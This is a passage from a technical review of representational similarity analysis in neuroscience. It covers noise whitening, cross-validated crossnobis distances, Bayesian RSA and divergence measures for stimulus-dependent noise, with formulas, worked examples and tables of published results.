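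Univariate normalization needs only the variances, which are much easier to estimate than the whole covariance matrix. In the earlier example with 200 channels and 980 independent residuals, the standard error of each variance estimate is only about 4.5% of the variance.

Whitening by the signal covariance is a different operation, although software may use the same word for it. The signal covariance describes how the average responses vary across stimuli, so whitening by it equalizes the differences that the dissimilarity matrix is meant to describe. If the averages of $K$ stimuli differ in $K-1$ independent directions, every distance becomes $\sqrt{2K}$, whatever it was before. The three distances between A, B and C all become 2.45.

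The signal can also enter by accident, when a researcher computes one covariance from all trials without first subtracting the average response to each stimulus. This gives the sum of the noise and signal covariances. The table shows the result when the three stimuli are equally frequent.

| Pair | No normalization | Each neuron divided by its noise | Whitened by the noise | Whitened by the signal | Whitened by noise plus signal |
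|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 2.45 | 1.26 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.47 | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| B and C | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4.71 | 2.45 | 2.06 |

With noise plus signal, the distance from A to C is only about 1.6 times the distance from A to B, when it should be three times.

Whitening features by their own covariance across stimuli can make representational similarity analysis much less accurate. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated responses to 200 stimuli and checked how often the analysis selected the set of 20 features that had generated the responses over a rival set. In one condition, the responses depended on the main dimension along which the stimuli differed. With Euclidean distances between the original features, the analysis selected the correct set in 85.4% of runs. After the features were whitened, accuracy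 fell close to the 50% expected by chance. This result is not an argument against whitening by the noise covariance, because no noise covariance was involved.

### Errors in the smallest eigenvalues

Whitening divides by the noise variance, so it is most sensitive to errors where that variance is smallest. A and C differ by 2 along the short axis of the noise, where the variance is 0.2, so their squared distance is 4/0.2 = 20. If the variance is underestimated as 0.1, the squared distance doubles to 40. D-prime rises from 4.47 to 6.32 and the implied error rate falls from 1.3% to 0.08%, although no decoder can actually do better. An error of the same size along the long axis, where the variance is estimated as 1.7 instead of 1.8, raises the squared distance between A and B by only 6%.

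Overestimates do not balance underestimates. If the estimated variance is 0.3, the squared distance is 13.3, and the average of 40 and 13.3 is 26.7, well above 20. For Gaussian noise with $P$ channels and $\nu$ independent residuals, the inverse of an unshrunk estimate is too large on average by the factor

$$\frac{\nu}{\nu-P-1}$$

With 200 channels and 980 residuals, squared distances are 26% too large on average. With 250 residuals, they are about five times too large. The factor is the same in every direction, so on average it preserves the order of the distances. But it differs between brain areas with different numbers of channels, and in any single estimate the error is much larger in some directions than in others.

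Errors in the estimated direction of the noise axes also distort the distances. If the estimated ellipse has the right shape but is tilted by 10 degrees, the squared distance between A and B is 24% too large, because a small part of their difference appears to lie along the short axis. The squared distance between A and C is only 3% too small. Shrinkage limits these errors in distance by raising the smallest eigenvalues of the estimated covariance.

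### Evidence on reliability

Most tests of whitening on real data measure reliability, which is how well dissimilarity matrices from different parts of the data agree. Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, compared several dissimilarity measures using simulations and four fMRI datasets from sensorimotor and visual regions. For every measure, matrices from two halves of the same person's data agreed better after whitening, so they recommended whitening as a general rule.

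Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018), in *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, came to the same conclusion for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head. In each of two sessions, sixteen people saw 92 images 20 to 30 times each. Whitening raised the correlation between the two sessions' dissimilarity matrices by 0.07 on average across dissimilarity measures. A second index, which also penalizes differences in the overall size of the distances, rose by 0.11. In most cases, whitening mattered more than the choice of dissimilarity measure.

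Univariate normalization accounted for a large part of the improvement, and the covariances added a smaller but statistically significant gain. The large effect of normalization is perhaps unsurprising for MEG, because the scanner had two kinds of sensors with different units. 204 sensors measured how the magnetic field changes over space, and 102 measured the field itself. Without scaling, the difference in units determines how much each kind counts.

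Reliability fell when Guggenmos and colleagues estimated the noise covariance from the period just before each image appeared. It rose when they used the whole recording or a separate estimate for each time point, both of which included the response to the image. They computed the covariance separately for each image and then averaged across images, which keeps the signal out of the estimate. They suspect that the baseline estimate reduced reliability because noise before an image differs from noise during it, not because the baseline period supplied too little data.

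Charest, Kriegeskorte and Kay (2018), in *GLMdenoise improves multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI data*, got a less favorable result when they tested the crossnobis distance with 31 people in four experiments. This distance whitens the responses and compares independent runs so that noise doesn't inflate the distances. Its matrices were significantly less reliable than those from their baseline method. However, the baseline used the correlation distance, with each voxel already scaled by its own error, so the two methods differed in whitening, the type of distance, and the use of independent runs. Charest and colleagues suggest that the crossnobis distance may need more data, or that Euclidean distances may be less stable than correlation distances.

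They got better results with GLMdenoise, a method that finds shared fluctuations in voxels unrelated to the task and adds them to the regression model as nuisance variables. With the correlation distance, it raised average reliability from 0.46 to 0.61. It also made crossnobis matrices more reliable. GLMdenoise removes the effect of shared fluctuations on the estimated responses, while whitening leaves the estimates as they are and gives noisy directions less weight.

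Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, tested whitening more directly on three existing fMRI datasets. They compared results with and without whitening for four measures: correlation distance, classifier accuracy, and cross-validated versions of the squared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. The table shows the number of measures for which whitening made a statistically significant difference.

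| Stimuli and brain region | People, stimuli, runs | Agreement between odd and even runs | Agreement between people | Match to a model's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings, primary visual cortex | 10, 16, 12 | Better for all 4 | Better for 3 | Better for 2 |
| Objects, lateral occipitotemporal cortex | 14, 54, 16 | Better for 2 | Better for 3 | Better for 2 |
| Videos of touch, temporoparietal junction | 21, 75, 6 | Worse for 1 | Worse for all 4 | Worse for all 4 |

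Results were also mixed in other regions from the object and video datasets. Univariate normalization had weaker effects. It helped with the gratings, but for the objects it helped only the correlation distance, and for the videos it made no significant difference.

Whitening still helped the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances when Ritchie and colleagues used only six runs of the grating data, so the number of runs does not explain the poor result for the videos. Aligning the grating data to a standard brain first made no difference either. Resampling remains a possible cause. Preprocessing of the video data reduced the voxel width from 2.7 to 2 millimeters, which multiplies the number of voxels by about 2.5 without adding information. Neighboring voxels then become partial copies of each other, the covariance gets many tiny eigenvalues, and whitening magnifies errors along the corresponding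 directions. Smoothing seemed to undo the harm in this dataset, which at least shows that spatial processing matters.

Ritchie and colleagues followed the usual practice of whitening each run by its own covariance, which may be another source of error. If the estimated variance along some axis is 0.1 in one run and 0.3 in another, the same difference of 2 becomes 6.3 in the first run and 3.7 in the second. Whitening then adds a discrepancy between runs that was not in the responses. Pooling the covariance over runs avoids this if the noise is similar in all of them.

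Ritchie and colleagues also point out that "Mahalanobis distance" can refer to different calculations. Their distance used the covariance of the estimated responses to the two stimuli across runs, whereas whitening used the covariance of the regression residuals across all the scans in a run. With one of the 12 runs left out for testing, they had only 22 response patterns from which to estimate the covariance for the distance. Because the two covariances differed, it still made sense to compute a Mahalanobis distance after whitening the data.

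The case for scaling MEG channels by their own noise is good, and also using the noise covariances adds a smaller benefit. In fMRI, whitening has helped most consistently in sensory regions. Ritchie and colleagues' results are enough to reject the advice to whiten everywhere, but researchers can't use them to predict which regions will benefit.

### Why a better measure can be less reliable

Whitening can reduce reliability even when the covariance is exactly right. Take the earlier population of 100 neurons with noise correlations of 0.1, where the variance is 10.9 along the shared direction and 0.9 along the 99 others. Suppose that the differences between stimuli are small compared with the noise. The random error in an estimated squared distance then has a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues:

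$$\sqrt{10.9^2+99\times0.9^2}=14.1$$

After whitening, all the eigenvalues are 1, and the same calculation gives 10. If two stimuli differ along the shared direction, whitening also divides their true squared distance by 10.9. The squared distance then shrinks by a factor of 7.7 relative to its error, so the matrix is harder to reproduce. If the stimuli differ along one of the other directions, whitening divides the squared distance by 0.9, which makes it about 1.6 times larger relative to its error.

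In the first case, the drop in reliability is no reason to skip whitening if the aim is to measure discriminability. The stimuli really are hard to tell apart, and the unwhitened distances are more reliable because they give most weight to a direction in which the noise is large. Something like this could have happened with Ritchie and colleagues' videos, but their data do not show whether this or a badly estimated covariance caused the drop.

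Conversely, a wrong distance can be reliable. If a researcher whitens both halves of the data with the same covariance, and that covariance contains 0.1 where the true value is 0.2, the squared distance between A and C is near 40 in both halves. A response that all stimuli share can have a similar effect. Without cross-validation, the correlation distance was the most reliable measure in Guggenmos and colleagues' MEG data, but its advantage over the Euclidean distance disappeared when they subtracted the average pattern across all images.

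Decoding new data is a more direct test of discriminability. Guggenmos and colleagues found that whitening raised their classifiers' accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points. They averaged several presentations before decoding, so the accuracies are higher than an observer could reach from a single response. The improvement shows that the whitening matrix captured real structure in the noise, but testing whether the distances rank all the image pairs correctly would require comparing them with decoding accuracy pair by pair.

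### Choosing between models in simulations

Researchers often use a dissimilarity matrix to find out which of several models best describes a brain region. Gao and colleagues tested this with simulated fMRI data for which they knew the correct model. Ten features of the stimuli produced different patterns of activity across 121 voxels in three runs, and a rival model had one of these features replaced. They chose the model whose matrix of squared distances correlated better with the matrix from the voxels.

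With 200 stimuli and heavy noise correlated between neighboring voxels, the crossnobis distance led to the right model in 66.5% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 59.8% for the squared Euclidean distance. With independent noise, the figures did not differ significantly (62.3% and 63.2%). Gao and colleagues caution that the crossnobis distance combines whitening and cross-validation, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. But whitening is the more likely source of the gain, because all the stimuli had the same noise and the same number of runs. Noise therefore inflated every squared Euclidean distance by the same expected amount, and adding a constant to every distance does not change a correlation.

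Pattern component modeling, which calculates how probable the whitened responses are under each model instead of comparing distances, benefited more clearly. Its accuracy rose from 94.7% with independent noise to 98.4% with correlated noise. Accuracy can rise because correlated noise has less variance in some directions, and whitening gives those directions more weight, as it did for A and C.

Representational similarity analysis with the correlation distance and no whitening identified the correct model in 88.2% of the simulations with correlated noise, far more often than with the crossnobis distance. The two analyses also computed the distances between the models' features differently, so this result does not show that the correlation distance measures distances between voxel patterns better. It does show that whitening can matter less than other choices in the analysis. The simulation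 also favored whitening, because the covariance was estimated from 600 independent samples of pure noise, about five per voxel, which a real fMRI experiment does not provide.

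## Correcting distances that noise has inflated

Whitening expresses distances in units of the noise, but a response averaged over a few trials still contains some error. A squared distance adds up the squares of these errors over all channels, so it comes out too large, and two stimuli that evoke the same response appear to differ.

### Where the extra distance comes from

Suppose the responses are already whitened, so that every channel has noise variance 1. The measured average for stimulus $i$ is $\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $1/n_i$ in each channel after $n_i$ repeats. The squared distance between two measured averages is

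$$\lVert\Delta\mu+\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j\rVert^2=\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2+2\,\Delta\mu^{T}(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)+\lVert\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j\rVert^2$$

The middle term is positive as often as negative and averages to zero. The last term is a sum of squares, so its errors cannot cancel. If the errors of the two stimuli are independent, each channel contributes $1/n_i+1/n_j$ on average, and with $P$ channels the expected squared distance is

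$$\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2+P\left(\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}\right)$$

With 100 channels and 8 repeats per stimulus, noise adds 100 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 25 to the squared distance on average. Two stimuli that no decoder could tell apart would therefore appear to have a d-prime of 5 and a decoding accuracy of 99%. Repeating the experiment would give a similar error each time, because the standard deviation of the estimate is only about 3.5. With 1,000 channels, the added squared distance rises to 250.

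When noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, the order of the distances is unaffected on average, but their ratios change. For example, adding 25 to true squared distances of 5 and 20 gives 30 and 45, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.5. The extra distance also makes it hard to compare brain regions or people, because their noise levels differ.

### How noise creates false structure

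The order also changes when some stimuli have fewer repeats than others, for example because the researcher discarded trials where the participant made an error. The table gives expected values for 100 channels.

| Repeats of the two stimuli | True squared distance | Expected measured value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 0 | 25 |
| 8 and 2 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 and 8 | 30 | 55 |

Two stimuli that evoke identical responses, one with 8 repeats and the other with 2, appear further apart than a pair that a decoder could tell apart 99.7% of the time. If half the stimuli in an experiment have 8 repeats and half have 2, those with 8 form a tight cluster even if the population responds identically to every stimulus.

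Noise that two stimuli share has the opposite effect. If slow fluctuations give the errors of two averages a correlation of $\rho$, part of the error cancels in the difference and the 25 becomes $25(1-\rho)$. Stimuli that always follow each other closely then look more alike than they are. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated four conditions with no signal and a noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbors in the sequence. They compared how well two models fitted the distances. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither model was right, but the first fitted better in 76.8% of the simulations because its groups consisted of neighbors.

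In fMRI, the regression that estimates the responses adds structure of its own. Blood oxygenation takes more than 12 seconds to rise and fall after a stimulus, so successive responses overlap. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, derive the covariance of the resulting errors across stimuli:

$$B=(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}\,\Sigma_t\,X(X^{T}X)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ holds the predicted time course for each stimulus, and $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noise across time points. With $P$ voxels, the squared distance is too large by $P(B_{ii}+B_{jj}-2B_{ij})$. If two predicted time courses have a correlation of 0.5 and the noise is independent over time, this excess is twice what it would be if the time courses did not overlap. Overlap makes it hard to attribute activity to one stimulus, so the regression tends to overestimate one response when it underestimates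 the other. Slow noise tends to reduce the excess because it gives stimuli that are close in time similar errors.

This can produce most of the similarity structure in a result. In a decision task with 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others, the patterns estimated in the orbitofrontal cortex of 24 people formed three groups. When Cai and colleagues ran the same analysis on random numbers, the resulting similarity matrix accounted for 84% of the variance in the real one. Using the raw signal 6 seconds after each event instead of regression doesn't solve the problem. When they did this with scans of people at rest, as if those people had been doing the task, their formula accounted for 51% of the variance in the similarities.

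### The crossnobis estimator

The extra distance comes from multiplying each error by itself. Suppose the 8 repeats come from four runs with 2 repeats each. Within one run, the difference between two averages has an error variance of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 per channel. The squared distance between the overall averages is the mean of 16 products, one for every combination of a run with itself or another run. If the two stimuli evoke the same response, the 4 products of a run with itself average 100 and the other 12 average zero. The mean is 400/16 = 25, as before. The crossnobis estimator leaves out the 4 products that cause the problem. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, describe the calculation for fMRI:

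1. In each run $m$, estimate the average response to each stimulus and subtract one from the other, which gives a difference vector $\delta_m$.
2. Estimate the noise covariance from the residuals of all runs, shrink it, and whiten the difference vectors. They found that a weight of about 0.4 on the diagonal target usually works well.
3. Multiply the whitened difference from one run by the whitened difference from another, channel by channel, and add up the products.
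4. Average the result over all pairs of different runs.

For $M$ runs, this amounts to

$$\tilde d=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\delta_m^{T}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta_n$$

The expected value is right because the errors average out. Each difference is the true difference plus an error, $\delta_m=\Delta\mu+\eta_m$, so each product has four parts. The first is the squared Mahalanobis distance, $\Delta\mu^{T}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. The two parts that contain a single error average to zero, and the last, $\eta_m^{T}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\eta_n$, does too if the errors in different runs are independent. The argument does not require Gaussian noise, equal numbers of repeats, or independent errors within a run. In the four-condition simulation, cross-validated distances brought the choice between the two wrong models back to an exact 50/50 split.

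The argument treats the covariance as fixed. In practice the covariance is estimated from the same runs, but with Gaussian noise the residuals are independent of the averages, so identical stimuli still have an expected distance of zero. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that other distances are off by a factor if the covariance is inaccurate. Cross-validation therefore does not remove the 26% inflation in the earlier example with 200 channels and 980 residuals.

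### Negative values and the cost in variance

Unlike a square, a product of two different vectors can be negative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two stimuli evoke the same response, the estimates scatter symmetrically around zero, so about half of them are negative. Setting the negative estimates to zero would bring the bias back. In the example with four runs, the average for identical stimuli would rise from 0 to about 1.6. A researcher who keeps the negative values can test across participants whether a distance exceeds zero.

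Leaving out products makes the estimate more variable. The part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by the factor $M/(M-1)$, so it doubles with two runs. The table shows this for two identical stimuli measured on 100 channels, with the 8 repeats of each stimulus divided among different numbers of runs.

| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared distance | 25 | 3.5 |
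| Crossnobis, 2 runs of 4 repeats | 0 | 5.0 |
| Crossnobis, 4 runs of 2 repeats | 0 | 4.1 |
| Crossnobis, 8 runs of 1 repeat | 0 | 3.8 |

Crossnobis estimates vary more than ordinary distance estimates, but this matters less for stimuli that really differ, because errors in the direction of the true difference affect both estimates equally. At a true squared distance of 30, the standard deviation is 6.5 for the ordinary distance and 6.8 for crossnobis with four runs.

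Whether the correction is worth this drawback depends on the noise. When Diedrichsen and colleagues added real signal to their simulation with correlated noise, uncorrected distances identified the right model 65.1% of the time. Cross-validated distances did worse with two partitions of the data and better with more. With independent noise, uncorrected distances always did better in this comparison, though the gap narrowed with more partitions. Few experimenters can be sure that their noise is independent and equal for all stimuli, so the correction seems a reasonable default when there are four or more runs.

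Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, recover some of the lost precision. They show that with two partitions, the cross-validated squared distance equals the average distance between different stimuli in different partitions, minus the average distance between repeats of the same stimulus in different partitions. They also include the distances between different stimuli in the same partition, which lowers the standard deviation from 5.0 to 4.3 in the example with two runs. Their version was slightly more reliable on MEG data and more accurate in simulations.

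The new distances require a stronger assumption, that the errors of two stimuli are as independent within a partition as they are between partitions. Caplette and Lippé meet it by assigning trials to partitions at random. If the partitions were fixed fMRI runs, a correlation of 0.15 between the errors within a run would shift the estimate for identical stimuli from 0 to about −4, while the original estimator's would stay at 0.

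This kind of correction does not fully work for the correlation distance, because noise pulls correlations toward zero by an amount that depends on the noise level. In MEG, for example, raw correlation distances start near 1 before the stimulus appears, when there is nothing to distinguish, and fall afterwards.

### When cross-validation fails

Noise that carries over from one run to the next reintroduces the bias. If the errors in the difference between two stimuli have a correlation of only 0.05 between runs, the expected crossnobis value for identical stimuli in the four-run example is 5 instead of 0. Carry-over that affects both stimuli equally adds no bias because it cancels in the difference. In fMRI, for example, the resting baseline shifts all the estimates in a run together.

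Recordings of neurons often have no separate runs. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, which used the firing rates of human neurons, divided each session's trials into five subsets and averaged the crossnobis distance over pairs of subsets. Trials in different subsets can then be close in time and share slow fluctuations. These shared fluctuations make the distance too large if the trials are of the same stimulus, and too small if they are of the two different stimuli. Using blocks of consecutive trials as the subsets, with gaps between the blocks, would reduce this risk.

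Cross-validation also fails to remove errors that repeat in every run, even when the noise is independent. If the regression assumes the wrong shape for the blood-oxygen response, each estimated pattern includes some of the response to the stimuli just before or after. When the stimulus order is the same in every run, this mixture repeats and cross-validation counts it as signal. Cai and colleagues recommend a different random order for each run and each participant.

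A change in the responses has the opposite effect. If the true difference between two stimuli keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees between two sessions, the distance computed across the sessions is half the correct value. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* deliberately uses this effect by computing distances between fingers across sessions, averaged over 36 pairs of runs, so that only differences that persisted over time would count.

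### Bayesian representational similarity analysis

Some experiments have only one run, or a task that fixes the order of events. For such cases, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian method for reducing bias in neural representational similarity analysis*, proposed to skip the estimated patterns altogether. Their method estimates a covariance matrix $U$ with one row and one column per stimulus, which describes how the true responses to different stimuli vary together across voxels. It models the whole time series $y_k$ of voxel $k$ as

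$$y_k\sim N\left(0,\;(s_k\sigma_k)^2\,XUX^{T}+\Sigma_k\right)$$

The first part of the covariance is the signal, where $\sigma_k$ is the voxel's noise level and $s_k$ is the strength of its response relative to that noise. The second part, $\Sigma_k$, is the noise covariance over time, under the assumption that the noise at each time point is a fraction of the previous value plus a new random part. The algorithm searches for the $U$ that makes the recorded data most probable, averaging over all the response patterns that could have produced them. Because the noise has its own term, $U$ does not have to account for it. The last step converts $U$ into correlations between stimuli.

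In the first test, Cai and colleagues simulated 500 voxels in 20 participants, using the timing of the 16-condition task. The signal-to-noise ratio, calculated from standard deviations, averaged 0.16, 0.31 or 0.63. At 0.16, with one run of about 10 minutes, the true structure was visible with the Bayesian method but almost invisible in the standard analysis, even after averaging over all participants. The test favored the Bayesian method because the simulated noise followed the model's assumptions, including independence between voxels. Cai and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of people who saw six kinds of animals. The resulting matrix resembled the participants' similarity judgments, with higher correlations between the animals.

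The 2019 version also models fluctuations that many voxels share, and its test was harder. Cai and colleagues took real resting scans from 24 people and added signals to about 4% of the roughly 4,800 voxels, with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.14 to 1.08 in those voxels. Over the simulations with two and four runs, the Bayesian estimates agreed better with the true similarities than those of any alternative. The next best method was the correlation between whitened patterns from different runs, which did better when the signal was strong. At the lowest signal level, the standard analysis with whitening gave estimates that were almost uncorrelated with the true similarities, with an average correlation of −0.06.

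The Bayesian estimates still had some bias. As Cai and colleagues simulated more participants with weak signals and one run each, the agreement between the average estimate and the truth leveled off below 1. They suspect that the model fits some of the shared fluctuations as responses to the task. They therefore check whether the fitted model predicts a new run better than a model without any task response. In 36 simulated groups, the check always rejected the model when the new run contained no signal. It was also conservative, almost always rejecting the model at the lowest signal level even when there was a signal.

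### How the assumptions differ

Crossnobis needs at least two runs with independent errors but assumes very little about the noise within each run. The Bayesian method can use a single run because it assumes much more. It assumes that responses and noise are Gaussian, that dependence over time takes a particular form, and that a few shared time courses can describe the fluctuations. Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that methods of this kind do not give unbiased distances, and that a wrong noise covariance across trials can favor the wrong model, much as uncorrected distances did in their four-condition simulation. If the assumptions hold, using the full probability of the data is the most powerful way to compare models.

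Cai and colleagues never tested crossnobis, so the simulations do not settle which approach is better. The cross-run measure in their comparison was a correlation, and noise in its denominator makes it too small. In their 2016 paper, they also object that, across runs, a stimulus can appear further from itself than from another stimulus. That is true of a plain distance between patterns from different runs, but crossnobis first takes the difference between stimuli within each run, so the distance from a stimulus to itself is always zero. By 2019, they described crossnobis as a possible good alternative when a study has several runs.

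Crossnobis is also better for measuring discriminability, because the Bayesian model draws each voxel's responses independently of the other voxels. $U$ therefore contains no information about whether the difference between two stimuli lies along a direction of large or small noise. In the two-neuron example, this difference in direction made the d-prime for A and C three times the d-prime for A and B. Distances computed from $U$ would not be estimates of d-prime.

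## Divergences for noise that changes with the stimulus

Whitening with a single covariance treats the noise as the same for every stimulus. If the noise differs between stimuli, the shared covariance is an average that may not describe the noise for any of them. Suppose one neuron's noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the stimuli and 3 for the other half, so the pooled variance is 5. Two low-noise stimuli whose mean responses are 2 apart have a d-prime of 2, and the best decoder is right 84% of the time. Two high-noise stimuli whose mean responses are 4 apart have a d-prime of 1.33, and the best decoder is right 75% of the time. Whitening with the pooled variance gives a distance of 0.89 for the first pair and 1.79 for the second, so the pair that is harder to tell apart gets twice the distance.

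A distance between averages also misses any information in the noise, such as a difference in scatter. Both problems are likely in real recordings. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) plots spike counts from an animal that saw gratings and natural scenes, and the noise clouds vary in size and direction across stimuli. The alternative to a single covariance is a divergence, which compares two whole response distributions.

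### Four ways to compare two distributions

Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of the population response $r$ to two stimuli. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures their overlap:

$$BC=\int\sqrt{p(r)\,q(r)}\,dr$$

The Bhattacharyya coefficient $BC$ is 1 if the two response distributions are identical and 0 if no response can occur under both stimuli. The Bhattacharyya distance is $B=-\ln BC$, and the Hellinger distance is $H=\sqrt{1-BC}$, which runs from 0 to 1.

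The Chernoff distance replaces the square root with unequal powers and picks the power that makes the overlap smallest:

$$C=\max_{0\le a\le 1}\left[-\ln\int p(r)^{a}\,q(r)^{1-a}\,dr\right]$$

At $a=\tfrac12$ the bracket equals the Bhattacharyya distance $B$, so $C$ is never smaller than $B$. Nielsen (2014) explains in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* that the Chernoff distance determines how fast the error rate falls as an observer receives more responses. With $n$ independent responses to the same stimulus, the error rate falls roughly as $e^{-nC}$ when $n$ is large.

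The Jeffreys divergence is based on the log-likelihood ratio $\ln(p/q)$, which measures how strongly a response favors one stimulus over the other. The average of this ratio over responses drawn from $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$. Adding the divergence in the opposite direction gives

$$J=\int\left(p(r)-q(r)\right)\ln\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}\,dr$$

Unlike the Hellinger distance, $J$ has no upper limit. It is infinite if some response occurs under one stimulus and never under the other, even if that response is very rare.

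Herrera-Esposito and Burge (2025), in *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis*, point out that the Bhattacharyya distance violates the triangle inequality, so it is not strictly a distance. For example, if three stimuli have equal noise and evenly spaced average responses along a line, the Bhattacharyya distance between the outer two is four times the distance between neighbors, which is more than the two neighboring distances combined. The Jeffreys divergence also violates the inequality, but the Hellinger distance satisfies it.

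The measures also grow at different rates. For two pairs of stimuli with d-primes of 1 and 8 and equal Gaussian noise, the Bhattacharyya distances are in the ratio 1 to 64 and the Hellinger distances about 1 to 3. A few very distinct pairs can therefore dominate an ordinary correlation between two matrices of Bhattacharyya distances. Hellinger distances are close to 1 for all easily distinguished pairs. Both measures rank the pairs in the same order, since one is an increasing function of the other.

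### The formula for Gaussian noise

If the responses to both stimuli are Gaussian, with covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ and average $\bar\Sigma=(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)/2$, the Bhattacharyya distance is

$$B=\frac18\,\Delta\mu^{T}\,\bar\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu+\frac12\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_1|\,|\Sigma_2|}}$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. The first term depends on the averages. It is one eighth of a squared Mahalanobis distance, computed with the mean covariance of these two stimuli instead of a covariance pooled over all of them. The second term depends only on the covariances and is zero when they are equal. In that case the whole expression reduces to $d'^2/8$, and the Chernoff distance has the same value.

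The Jeffreys divergence for $P$ channels is

$$J=\frac12\,\Delta\mu^{T}\left(\Sigma_1^{-1}+\Sigma_2^{-1}\right)\Delta\mu+\frac12\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2)-2P\right]$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It also splits into a term for the averages and a term for the covariances, and with equal covariances it is exactly $d'^2$. A researcher can put the two terms into separate dissimilarity matrices, to see whether stimuli differ mainly in their average responses or in their noise.

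The covariance term can be large even if no single neuron carries any information about the stimulus. For example, two neurons might each have the same mean and unit variance under both stimuli, but have a noise correlation of 0.8 for one stimulus and −0.8 for the other. The average of the two covariance matrices has determinant 1 and each individual matrix has determinant 0.36, so $B=\tfrac12\ln(1/0.36)=0.51$. An observer can identify the stimulus correctly about 80% of the time by checking whether the two neurons deviate from their means in the same direction or in opposite directions.

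Small differences in variance also add up across a population. Suppose 100 independent neurons have the same average responses to two stimuli, but each has variance 1 for one stimulus and 1.5 for the other. Each neuron contributes about 0.01 to $B$, for a total of 1.02, and the best decoder gets only about 8% of trials wrong.

### From overlap to error

The best possible decoder chooses whichever stimulus makes the observed response more probable. If both stimuli are equally frequent, its error rate, the Bayes error, is

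$$P_e=\frac12\int\min\left(p(r),q(r)\right)dr$$

This integral is usually intractable in many dimensions, but the Bhattacharyya coefficient gives limits on it. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product, so $P_e\le BC/2$. For the other limit, $\sqrt{pq}$ is also the square root of the smaller density times the larger. The smaller density integrates to $2P_e$ and the larger to $2-2P_e$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives $BC\le 2\sqrt{P_e(1-P_e)}$. Solving for $P_e$ and writing $BC$ as $e^{-B}$ gives

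$$\frac12\left(1-\sqrt{1-e^{-2B}}\right)\;\le\;P_e\;\le\;\frac12\,e^{-B}$$

Consider one neuron with the same average response to two stimuli and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The Mahalanobis distance is 0, which implies guessing, with an error of 50%. The Bhattacharyya distance is

$$B=\frac12\ln\frac{(1+9)/2}{1\times3}=\frac12\ln\frac{5}{3}\approx0.26$$

The bounds put the Bayes error between 18% and 39%. The exact error is about 26%, which a decoder reaches by choosing the noisier stimulus whenever the response is more than 1.57 from the average. The Chernoff distance is 0.28, and using it lowers the upper bound only from 38.7% to 37.7%.

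The Jeffreys divergence for this neuron is 3.56. Two stimuli with equal noise and the same $J$ would have a d-prime of 1.89 and an accuracy of 83%, well above the true 74%. Matching $B$ instead gives an accuracy of 76%, which is much closer. $J$ overstates the separation because it averages the strength of the evidence, and a few extreme responses provide far more evidence than is needed to decide between the stimuli. For example, a response 6 units from the average has a log-likelihood ratio of about 15 in favor of the noisier stimulus.

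The bounds guarantee the order of two pairs only if their distances are far apart. A second pair would need a Bhattacharyya distance above about 1.0 for its upper bound to fall below the first pair's lower bound of 18%. *A Distance-Based Branch and Bound Feature Selection Algorithm* (Frank, Geiger and Yakhini, 2012) gives an example in which the order depends on the number of measurements. It compares two types of independent Gaussian measurement, which could equally be two types of neuron. For both types, the first stimulus has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the second stimulus, type A has mean −2.03 and standard deviation 1.39, and type B has mean 0.94 and standard deviation 0.40. The table also gives the three distances for a single neuron of each type.

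| Type | Error, one neuron | Error, five neurons | Bhattacharyya | Chernoff | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.5% | 2.53% | 0.375 | 0.385 | 3.3 |
| B | 20.8% | 2.29% | 0.371 | 0.418 | 5.3 |

One type A neuron discriminates the stimuli with fewer errors than one type B neuron, but five type B neurons make fewer errors than five of type A. The Bhattacharyya and Jeffreys measures add up over independent neurons, so each ranks the two types the same way at every population size and must be wrong at one of these two sizes. The Chernoff distance is larger for type B, which is the correct order for large populations. The differences in error here are so small that a researcher would rarely care about them, but this reversal means that a divergence cannot replace the error rate as a definition of discriminability.

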